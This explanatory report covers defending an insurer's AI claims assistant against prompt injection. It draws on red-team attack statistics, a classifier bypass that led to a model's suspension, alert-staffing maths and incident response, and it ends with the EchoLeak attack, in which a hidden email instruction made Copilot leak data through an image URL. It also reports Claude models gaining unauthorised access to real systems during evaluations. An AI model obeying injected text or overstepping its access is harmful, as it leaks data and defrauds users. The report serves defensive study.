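In the coding and computer use tests, an automated attacker from the security testing company Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. The safeguards were probes that check each tool result before the model acts on it. The browser tests had ten attempts per scenario and added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past checks on both incoming tool results and outgoing tool calls.

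These figures go out of date quickly. In July, Anthropic put the attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding at 0.56%, with 13 scenarios breached. By September the rate was 2.68%, with 27 scenarios breached. A stronger attacker might explain the rise. Gray Swan had meanwhile corrected an error in some earlier tests, but it concerned runs labelled as having no extended reasoning, so it does not account for the change.

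The attack success rate also rose on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, which collects successful attacks from public competitions, after newer attacks were added. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the set from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic reported 4.8%. The tests differed in other ways too. In September, for example, some requests went to an older model when a classifier flagged them. Still, a buyer who relied on the July figure would have been too optimistic by September.

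The two kinds of test can rank models in opposite orders. Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed benchmark, with an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, but it did much worse than Opus 5 against the trained attacker in coding. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, an advantage few real attackers have. Even so, someone choosing between the two models for a coding agent from the benchmark alone would have picked the one that the attacker breached more often.

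Other providers may give buyers less information. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors (the links between a model and outside services).

### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, then

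chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2% and k = 15, this is 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. In the July test, Anthropic reported 0.2% for one attempt against Opus 5 but only 2.0% for 15. Rounding does not fully explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Using the average success rate, the formula predicts that 200 attempts at each scenario would breach about two-thirds of the scenarios, but the attacker breached only one of the 14. In that scenario, the success rate was about 7.5% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 69% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

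An older result has the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

So the formula tends to overstate the risk for an average system and badly understate it for a weak one. The insurer can't tell from a published average whether its own system is average or weak, so it needs to test its own refund process. The formula can also understate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

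### Whether resistant models still need detectors

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the lack of successful attacks in the browser tests. If models learn to ignore injected instructions, a deployer could avoid the cost and false alarms of a separate detector.

But attackers breached none of the 129 scenarios only when the model had its safeguards. Without them, attackers breached 11. Even with no breaches in the test, the true breach rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). According to the September card, the attacks in the browser test came from work on Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the newer models. Anthropic says that human testers consistently find more inventive attacks than automated systems do, and its public bounty programme for attacks on Opus 5 had not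 yet started when it published that model's card.

The best evidence for relying on the model's own resistance comes from Sonnet 5. Attacks on it in coding succeeded 0.3% of the time without probes, compared with 2.05% for Fable 5.1 with probes. Adding probes prevented about 17 successes in 8,000 attempts on Sonnet 5, but nearly 600 on Fable 5.1. A deployer with the more resistant model gains far less from the same detector and may reasonably tolerate fewer false alarms from it.

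More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks, though. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 in most respects, but without safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts against its browser agent succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. An insurer that changed models to get better answers could lose most of its protection without noticing. A detector outside the model gives the insurer some protection in the meantime, if the insurer has tested the detector with the new model.

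Detection can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and otherwise has a probability d of leading the insurer to shut the attacker out. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, and d is measured over all attempts, then

chance that the attacker succeeds first = p ÷ (p + d)

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being detected (d, an invented figure), an attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding before being detected, however many attempts they make. With no detector, 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. So even a detector that misses 19 attempts in 20 is useful, provided that somebody acts on its alerts and the attacker can't return under another name.

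Kale and Vishwanath found another reason why a mediocre detection rate may be good enough. In new applications, the agent ignored many of the attacks that their probe missed. For four of the six models, the agent fell for far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones. This is encouraging, but the attacks they tested were fixed. An adaptive attacker would look for text that fools both the probe and the agent.

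### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Resistance to injection helps little when the user is the attacker. Anthropic faced that problem in June 2026 with a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert.

On 9 June, Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that checked for dangerous requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the classifiers sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to a weaker model.

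Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when an outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the release. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

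Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

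### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. Some invented scores show how the margin is meant to work. Suppose dangerous requests score 0.8 or more, and a disguise lowers any request's score by 0.25. A dangerous request that would have scored 0.9 then scores 0.65 and gets past a threshold of 0.7. If Anthropic lowers the threshold to 0.4, the classifier blocks that request, and the disguise gets only milder requests through, such as one whose score drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

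However, the classifier also blocks every legitimate request with a score between 0.4 and 0.7. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News points out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the safeguards disrupted by mistake.

Blocking affected some users more than others, which an average over all users does not show. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. Users whose requests were blocked got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is better than a refusal but is not the model they had chosen. The new classifier then made things worse for programmers by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

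Anthropic later allowed at least some of the work that the margin blocked in June. From July it let anyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and in September it did the same for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 causes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5.

### Two readings of the episode

Critics of detection can point out that outsiders got past some of the strongest safeguards on the market within three days. The earlier test with 30 public techniques did not reveal this vulnerability, because the Amazon researchers used a different technique. The figure of over 99% has the same weakness, since it measures the new classifier on the attack Anthropic built it to stop. A slightly different attack might succeed much more often, and each repair may block more honest users.

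Supporters of detection can reply that the failure was tolerable. The bypass gave users nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models, and no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known by the end of June. Anthropic repaired the detector in under three weeks without retraining the model. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

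The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass did little harm. It is much weaker evidence about detection, because an attack can be harmless for reasons unrelated to the detector. The known facts don't show whether the classifier reliably protects the most dangerous material or whether nobody had yet attacked it hard enough.

A controlled test could distinguish between the critics' and supporters' views. Independent attackers who had seen neither the Amazon report nor the classifier's training data would get the same time and number of attempts against the old and new classifiers. The testers would set both to the same false alarm rate on a sample of ordinary traffic, so that the new one could not score better just by blocking more. They would count only answers that gave real help with dangerous tasks beyond what weaker models provide, and would record how long attackers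 took to get the first one. If the new classifier stopped the Amazon technique but new attacks got past it as quickly as they got past the old one, the critics would be right. If attackers kept reaching the margin but almost never the core, the supporters would have a strong case.

The tests in the September card partly answer this question. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per task, with feedback whenever a classifier blocked it, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Because these attackers could adapt, the results are more informative than those from the 30 public techniques. But neither test compared the June classifier with its replacement at the same false alarm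 rate, so it is unclear how much of the added protection came from better detection and how much from blocking more honest requests.

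## False alarms, staff and the time to respond

Anthropic's classifiers act without human review, so their false alarms disrupt honest users. If the insurer has people check each flagged message instead, false alarms add to its staff's workload. Whether staff can keep up depends mainly on the false alarm rate, because nearly all messages are harmless.

### How many alerts the insurer would get

Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 100,000 daily messages are hostile, that its detector catches 95% of them, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per alert. All three figures are assumptions. Then

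alerts per day = (detection rate × hostile messages) + (false alarm rate × harmless messages)

precision = (detection rate × hostile messages) ÷ alerts per day

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 9.5 hostile messages and about 1,000 harmless ones on an average day. Precision is under 1%, and reviewing the roughly 1,010 alerts takes 84 hours. At a rate of 0.05%, there are about 60 alerts, precision is 16%, and review takes 5 hours. The table shows how these results change with the number of hostile messages.

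| Hostile messages per day | Alerts at 1% | Precision | Review hours | Alerts at 0.05% | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 83 | 51 | 1.9% | 4 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 0.9% | 84 | 60 | 16% | 5 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 8.7% | 91 | 145 | 66% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,940 | 49% | 162 | 1,000 | 95% | 83 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, an increase from one attack a day to ten adds only about nine alerts. Nobody would notice this in the totals, because the number of false alarms would vary by around 30 from day to day by chance. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only one more attack every two days, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would save 79 hours of work a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

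The lower rate in the table, Anthropic's 0.05%, may not be achievable for a claims assistant because it was for weapons requests, which are rare and fairly distinctive. GovTech's judge had a false alarm rate of 3.9% in a test that included harmless look-alikes. At that rate, the insurer would get about 3,900 false alerts a day.

Five minutes may also be too short. The *Baseline for Security Operations* from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC) allows about 15 minutes per incident, which would turn the 5 hours into 15. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) uses 10 minutes per alert, and calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. A company called TandemTrace sponsored that paper, which argues for adding AI to security teams, but the arithmetic is right (750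 hours is about 94 eight-hour shifts).

In *Stressed SOC?*, Expel, which sells outsourced monitoring, plans for analysts to spend 70% of their working hours on alerts, which leaves time for training and for improving the detectors. That gives each analyst 28 hours a week for alerts. The insurer would need 21 analysts at the 1% rate and between one and two at the 0.05% rate, before allowing for holidays.

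### Ways to reduce the load, and what they miss

Automatic blocking removes the review work by turning away everyone the detector flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that would be 1,000 honest customers a day. Some would complain, but others would give up, and the insurer might never learn that the detector was wrong about them. Blocking also shows attackers immediately which wordings fail.

A less drastic response is to limit what the system will do. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, and the insurer could similarly let its assistant answer a flagged customer but not issue a refund. This reduces the harm from each false alarm but not the number of them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic consulted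 experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. An insurer that rents a detector would have to ask the seller for such a change.

Grouping lets a reviewer see related alerts together. According to SANS Institute (2026), security practitioners complain of too many alerts that don't connect, and 24% of their leaders name the lack of an organisation-wide view as their biggest barrier, ahead of staff shortages. Suppose a chain of garages uses an invoice template with a white-text footer that sets off the detector 300 times a day. One review could close all 300 alerts and save about 25 hours. But a hostile invoice on the same template could end up in the group, and the reviewer would close it unread. The insurer can reduce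 this risk by grouping alerts only when the flagged text is identical.

In a cascade, a second detector checks what the first one flags. If it keeps 90% of the hostile messages and 5% of the false alarms (invented figures), the 1,010 alerts fall to about 59. The overall detection rate drops from 95% to 85.5%, or about one more missed attack a day. The reduction in alerts depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both flag the same harmless phrases, most of the false alarms will remain.

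The second detector can also rank alerts, so people read the worst first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. With a 1% false alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

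Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count attacks that both miss. The assessment also comes after the response, which is too late to stop a jailbreak. Text that has taken control of the model might also influence its assessment. Still, Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

With sampling, staff read only a random share of the alerts. Reading one in ten would take 8.4 hours a day at the 1% rate, but would find only about one of the 9.5 hostile messages. Sampling is better for measuring precision than for stopping attacks, though it needs large samples. If precision is 0.94%, a sample of 100 alerts has a 39% chance of containing no attacks. Sampling unflagged messages would find very few missed attacks. If the system missed one attack every two days, someone who read 1,000 unflagged messages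 daily would find one about every 200 days.

Checking fewer things may be the most effective change. The refund rule described earlier checks only the assistant's refunds, about 200 a day. If 5% of them go to a new account soon after the assistant has read an outside document, the rule produces 10 alerts a day. Even at 15 minutes each, including a call to the customer, they would take two and a half hours. The rule would not catch a false telephone number in a reply, so the insurer would still want some screening of text, perhaps with a high threshold.

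### Why one seat needs five people

Reviewers also have to be there when the alert arrives. The share of attacks that the insurer stops is roughly

detection rate × share of alerts reviewed in time × share of reviewed attacks that the reviewer recognises

Suppose the payment software pays at once unless someone intervenes, reviewers work 10 hours out of 24, attacks arrive evenly, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see. The insurer stops 0.95 × 0.42 × 0.9, or about 36% of attacks. If the software instead holds each flagged refund until a reviewer has seen it, the insurer stops 0.95 × 1 × 0.9, or about 86%, with the same staff and detector.

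Holding everything overnight isn't always possible. A bank may have promised instant payments, or an agent may be running a system that can't wait until morning. Someone must then be on duty at all hours, however few alerts there are. Emergency call centres have the same problem, and APCO International's *Estimate Staffing For Coverage Positions*, a worksheet from an association for emergency communications staff, gives the calculation:

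people per seat = hours to cover ÷ hours each person is available

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,736 hours a year (24 hours × 7 days × 52 weeks). A full-time contract of 40 hours a week comes to 2,080 hours a year. APCO International's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)* subtracts holidays, sickness, training and other leave from that total. If those take 330 hours, each person is available for 1,750 hours, and the seat needs five people.

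Five people can be too few to staff one seat around the clock. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that the city's emergency dispatchers were available for only 58% of their possible hours, partly because of breaks and a paid one-hour lunch. If that means 58% of 2,080 hours, one seat needs just over seven people, or about five and a half without the breaks. A security team might let an alert wait during a meal break, but only if its deadlines allow it. Expel's *How do I know if my SOC is overwhelmed?* recommends at least eight to ten analysts for round-the-clock work, though Expel benefits if buyers decide they can't do this themselves.

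With 60 alerts a day, one analyst on duty would spend only about a fifth of the time reviewing them, so the insurer could give the job to people who already watch for stolen passwords and malware. With 1,010 alerts a day, an average of three and a half people would have to be reviewing at any moment, which would require four seats and about 20 employees to fill them.

### In-house, shared or outsourced cover

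Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, reports that 79% of security operations teams work around the clock and that the most common team size is 2 to 10 people. A team at the lower end of that range can't keep even one person on duty at all times using only its own staff.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* describes a subscription service for organisations with limited resources, and a hybrid in which the organisation handles monitoring and incident response itself but outsources specialist work such as malware analysis. The insurer could also have its own staff on duty in working hours and an outside company at night.

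| Cover | People the insurer employs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, all hours | About 5 per seat | Reviewers know the claims process and can call customers | Expensive when there are few alerts, and two absences can leave a gap |
| Shared, with an outside company at night | About 2 for a 10-hour day, seven days a week | Difficult cases wait only until morning | Two handovers a day, and night staff may lack access or authority |
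| Outsourced | Someone to manage the contract and make decisions | Quickest to start | Analysts may not know what a normal refund looks like |

WA SOC puts the starting price of outsourced work at A$40,000 a year for 200 hours, with 120 hours for investigating incidents and 80 for improving detection. It expects 40 to 60 incidents a month. The insurer would produce that many alerts in a day, even with the better detector. Spending five minutes on each alert at the same hourly price of A$200 would cost about A$360,000 a year. An outside company also needs permission in its contract to hold refunds or cut off the assistant, because otherwise it could see money being lost but not stop it.

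### Pay, shortages and training

An entry-level security analyst in the United States earns about $98,333 a year, according to Expel's *Why building a 24×7 SOC is getting harder*, so five would cost about $490,000 in pay alone. At the 1% false alarm rate, the insurer's analysts spend almost nine hours on review for each attack they catch, which costs about $420 in pay. If the attacker was seeking a refund that the payment software already limits to £100, the review costs more than the theft. Review at that rate makes sense only if attacks can do greater harm, such as exposing medical records. At a 0.05% false alarm rate, the review costs about $25 per attack caught.

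Respondents to SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) ranked meaningful work as the best way to keep staff, and pay fourth. Someone who reads a hundred harmless messages for each hostile one may not find the work very meaningful, so a detector that raises many false alarms could also increase staff turnover. Managers may be slow to notice this. In the same survey, 59% of security leaders thought that management paid close attention to hiring and retention, but only 32% of practitioners agreed.

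Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that lack of skilled staff was the most common answer when practitioners named their main challenge. Only 14% chose it, so this is weaker evidence of a general shortage than the headline suggests. The insurer has the narrower problem of finding people who can tell whether an unusual sentence in an invoice caused an unusual refund, and few security analysts have had much practice at that.

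Analysts need training even when they have good software. SANS found that 79% of teams use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Teams with skilled staff also rated their technology higher, giving it an average grade of 2.76 compared with 2.14 from less capable teams. Skilled people may get more out of the same tools, or well-funded organisations may have both better people and better tools. Organisations could start training cheaply by giving analysts past alerts with the verdicts removed and comparing their decisions with those of someone who knows the model well.

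### Who decides what

Six jobs need an owner. In a small company one person can do several of them.

| Role | Work on the windscreen claim |
|---|---|
| System owner | Decides what the assistant may do and accepts the remaining risk |
| Detection engineer | Writes the refund rule, sets thresholds and checks that the logs arrive |
| Analyst | Reads the alert, examines the invoice, and releases or cancels the refund |
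| Model specialist | Tests whether the hidden line caused the request and whether a proposed fix works |
| Privacy counsel | Decides who may read customers' letters, how long to keep them, and whether the law requires the insurer to report a leak |
| Person with shutdown authority | Decides whether to switch the assistant off and when to restart it |

Different people should do some of these jobs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that a security operations team is often separate from the staff who run the service, so that nobody checks their own work. The system owner also has a reason to explain away an alert, because they may have promised the board faster claims processing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considers three incident handlers the absolute minimum for a response team, and advises against hiring junior ones unless the team is very big. An insurer with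 one trained analyst is therefore well below that minimum, whatever detectors it has bought.

MITRE (2022) sets out eleven strategies for security operations teams, the second of which is to give them the authority to do their job. How much authority an analyst needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Pausing the assistant's refunds for an hour delays about 8 payments, so the analyst on duty should be able to do it without asking. Switching off the whole assistant for an hour leaves about 4,000 messages unanswered, which is a good reason to reserve that decision for a named person.

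That person will sometimes be asleep or on a plane. If they answer the phone in time nine times out of ten, the analyst will reach nobody in one emergency out of ten. Adding an equally reliable deputy, whose absences are unrelated to the first person's, reduces this to one in a hundred. For the remaining cases, the insurer can state in writing that the analyst may switch the assistant off if nobody answers within ten minutes, and that nobody will blame the analyst for a false alarm. Restarting the assistant can wait for the named person, because it's rarely as urgent as stopping it.

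### The first hour of an incident

Suppose the garage has found a gap in the refund rule, which checks only documents from the past seven days. Its hidden line now instructs the assistant to request the refund once the claim is more than a week old. Four refunds have already gone through. At 19:40 on Saturday, the assistant requests a fifth, but this customer has just sent another document, which puts a new mark on the claim. So the rule holds the payment, finds the four earlier refunds to the same account, and sends an urgent alert.

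By 19:45 the analyst has compared the invoice's extracted text with the page as displayed and found the hidden line. She records the time, declares an incident and pauses all refunds in the payment software. The pause comes first because it stops further losses without destroying evidence.

She then disables the assistant's credentials, the keys and access tokens it uses to prove its identity to other software. Closing the chat window or stopping the model isn't enough, because a token can remain valid and another process may be using it. She disables the assistant's account so that it can't obtain new tokens, revokes the ones it has, ends its running sessions, and removes its unpaid requests from the payment queue. Finally, she sends a test request with an old token to confirm that the payment software rejects it. Disabling a shared account also stops the other programs that use it, so the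 assistant should have its own account from the start.

From about 19:55 she preserves the evidence. She has disabled the account but not deleted it, because deletion could remove the record of what it did. She suspends any automatic deletion of logs, then copies the logs, the original PDFs, the detector thresholds and whatever the assistant has written to its long-term memory. She hashes each file so that investigators can later check whether anyone has altered it. Restarting the assistant before copying its memory might erase the hostile instruction stored there.

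Some business customers have an agreement under which the provider keeps none of their conversations, so the provider may have no copy to check. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a public beta for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Where records are kept, they can be useful long after the event. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the company's July 2026 review of stored test transcripts, which began after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

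At 20:10 a colleague asks the bank to recall the four payments. The analyst searches other claims for the same account number and hidden text, and checks whether the assistant sent customer data anywhere. Privacy counsel needs the result of that check early, because the law may set a short deadline for reporting a leak. To confirm the cause, the model specialist runs copies of the invoice, with and without the hidden line, through a test version of the assistant. The specialist runs each copy more than once, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

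By 20:40 the person with shutdown authority has enough information to decide. The assistant can keep answering questions under a new account with no access to payments, while staff handle refunds until Monday. The detection engineer will change the rule so that its mark stays on a claim until the claim closes.

When her shift ends, the analyst has to hand over the incident. *Passing the Baton* (2026) explains that this is hard because the work is often not routine and responders keep a lot of information in their heads. Incidents that last several days require repeated handovers, to night staff or to teams in other time zones. The analyst's note should therefore include what she has ruled out and what she has switched off. Otherwise, the next shift may restore the payment access to clear a backlog.

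An insurer that attempts all this for the first time during a real attack will probably take much longer than an hour. WA SOC recommends practising the response to common and serious events at least once a year. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 73% of security decision makers said their organisation would not be fully ready for a major attack tomorrow. The figure comes from a survey of 600 senior IT and security leaders by Sygnia, which sells incident response and whose guide the article promotes. Few people would say they were fully ready, so the figure is better evidence that security decision makers have doubts than that their organisations could not respond.

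### How Anthropic staffed its response

Anthropic got its extra safeguard staff for Fable 5 by transferring people from other teams in the month before launch. An insurer can't do the same, because few people in its other departments understand language models. After the suspension in June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and invited outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks.

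That team watches for reports from people, which are far fewer than a detector's alerts and usually come with an explanation, but can still lead to disputes. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen but contest a finding's severity, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. A common severity scale would at least make these disputes more specific.

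### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies share a scale for ranking security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposed scale for AI jailbreaks as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, followed in November with a proposal for a CVSS-style jailbreak rating.

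Anthropic's draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
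| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level. The assessor can raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak can be combined with others, but can't lower it.

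Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to defend its view that the June bypass of Fable 5 was minor.

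The insurer can't use the scale as written to decide which alerts to read first, because it needs to know how much one event could cost it and the scale measures what a technique adds to an attacker's abilities. The garage's hidden line gives nobody a new ability to attack computers, so it would be rated CJS-0 even if it emptied the refund account.

The insurer can adapt the criteria, though. Instead of capability gain, it can assess how much money or data the attack could reach with the assistant's tools. It can measure breadth by the number of claims on which the same line would work, and ease of weaponisation by how often the line succeeds when the model specialist tests it. For discoverability, it can check whether the trick is public or has already arrived from more than one sender.

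The insurer would do better to sort alerts by possible loss than by total score, and to use the other three criteria only to rank alerts with similar losses. If each criterion runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that makes the assistant talk like a pirate might score 1 for harm and 4 on each of the other three, a total of 13. A single, difficult attack that exposes every customer's medical records might score 4 for harm and 1 on each of the others, a total of 7. Anthropic's assessors can correct such a result by raising the level, but an analyst with sixty alerts has no time to reconsider each total.

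It also needs to account for how long remains before the harm becomes irreversible, which Anthropic's scale does not. If an £85 refund will go out in two minutes and the payment software is already holding a £5,000 one, the analyst should deal with the £85 refund first, because the larger one will still be there afterwards.

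## Who must detect: the model provider or the organisation using it

The analyst who stopped the garage's refunds that Saturday worked from the insurer's own records. She could see that several payments were going to one account, but not whether the garage had sent the same hidden line to other insurers that rent the same model. The model provider might have been able to find that out, but it couldn't have known that the account was missing from the customers' files.

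Each party can therefore argue that detection is mainly the other's job. Who is right depends on the attack and on how the insurer obtained its assistant.

### What each party can see

A provider can run activation probes on its models. Microsoft (2025) describes TaskTracker, a probe from its own research that detects injected instructions. A large provider can also collect far more attacks than most customers will see. Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked its defences, and it released the resulting set of over 370,000 prompts.

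But the provider usually knows the insurer only as a single customer. The assistant sends all 100,000 daily messages under the insurer's credentials. Unless the insurer adds an identifier for each policyholder, the provider can't distinguish one persistent attacker from hundreds of honest people.

The insurer knows who its customers are, which garages it has approved, what the assistant is allowed to do and how many refunds it makes on a normal day. It can also ring a customer to check.

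| Attack on the insurer | The provider alone | The insurer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The garage's hidden line requests a refund to the garage's account | May detect the injected instruction, but can't tell that the account is wrong | Can catch the account with its refund rule, even if no detector flags the invoice |
| A thief with a stolen login politely asks for a refund to a new account | Misses it, because the text is ordinary | Can notice the new device and new bank details |
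| A hidden line makes the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number | Misses it unless the instruction looks suspicious | Catches it only by comparing numbers in replies with its own list |
| Someone tries a new jailbreak on many companies' chatbots, a few times each | Can link the attempts | Sees a few odd messages |
| A rival copies the assistant's answers through hundreds of fake customer accounts | Sees one busy customer | Can see that the accounts are new and ask similar questions |
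| An attacker exploits a flaw in the provider's own filter | Can find the cause and repair it | Sees the effects at most |

The provider's wider view becomes more useful if deployers report what they find. Suppose a gang sends one hostile invoice to each of 60 insurers, and each insurer has an independent 5% chance of noticing the fraud and telling the provider. Then

chance that at least one insurer reports it = 1 − 0.95^60

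which is about 95%. The provider can then look for the same hidden line in the other insurers' traffic and warn them. This fails if insurers consider an £85 fraud too small to report, or if the provider keeps the warning to itself.

### Three ways to obtain an assistant

The claims assistant in the windscreen example uses a rented model, but the insurer could instead have bought a finished product or hosted an open-weight model itself.

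| | Finished product | Model rented through an interface | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the model state | Provider | Provider | Insurer |
| Who has the full text | Provider, and the insurer as far as the product's logs allow | Both | Insurer |
| Who controls tool calls | Mostly the provider, within settings the insurer chooses | Insurer | Insurer |
| Who can see attacks on other organisations | Provider | Provider | Nobody, unless users of the model share reports |
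| Who can repair a faulty detector | Provider | Whichever party runs it | Insurer |

With a rented model, the insurer's own software carries out each refund, so the insurer can apply a rule before the refund goes through. A finished product may not allow such a rule. Self-hosting gives the insurer the most evidence but also the most work. The insurer would have to train and maintain its own probes, and no provider would be watching for attacks on its behalf.

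Like David C, Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through, even in its own products. In its guidance for developers, it also recommends monitoring the system's behaviour, but a customer can do this only as far as the product allows.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security made Copilot leak that material by sending an employee one email.

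The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee, with no mention of AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier did not block it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. It followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the researchers without the employee having to click on anything. The attack also got past a filter for outside links and a restriction on where images could come from.

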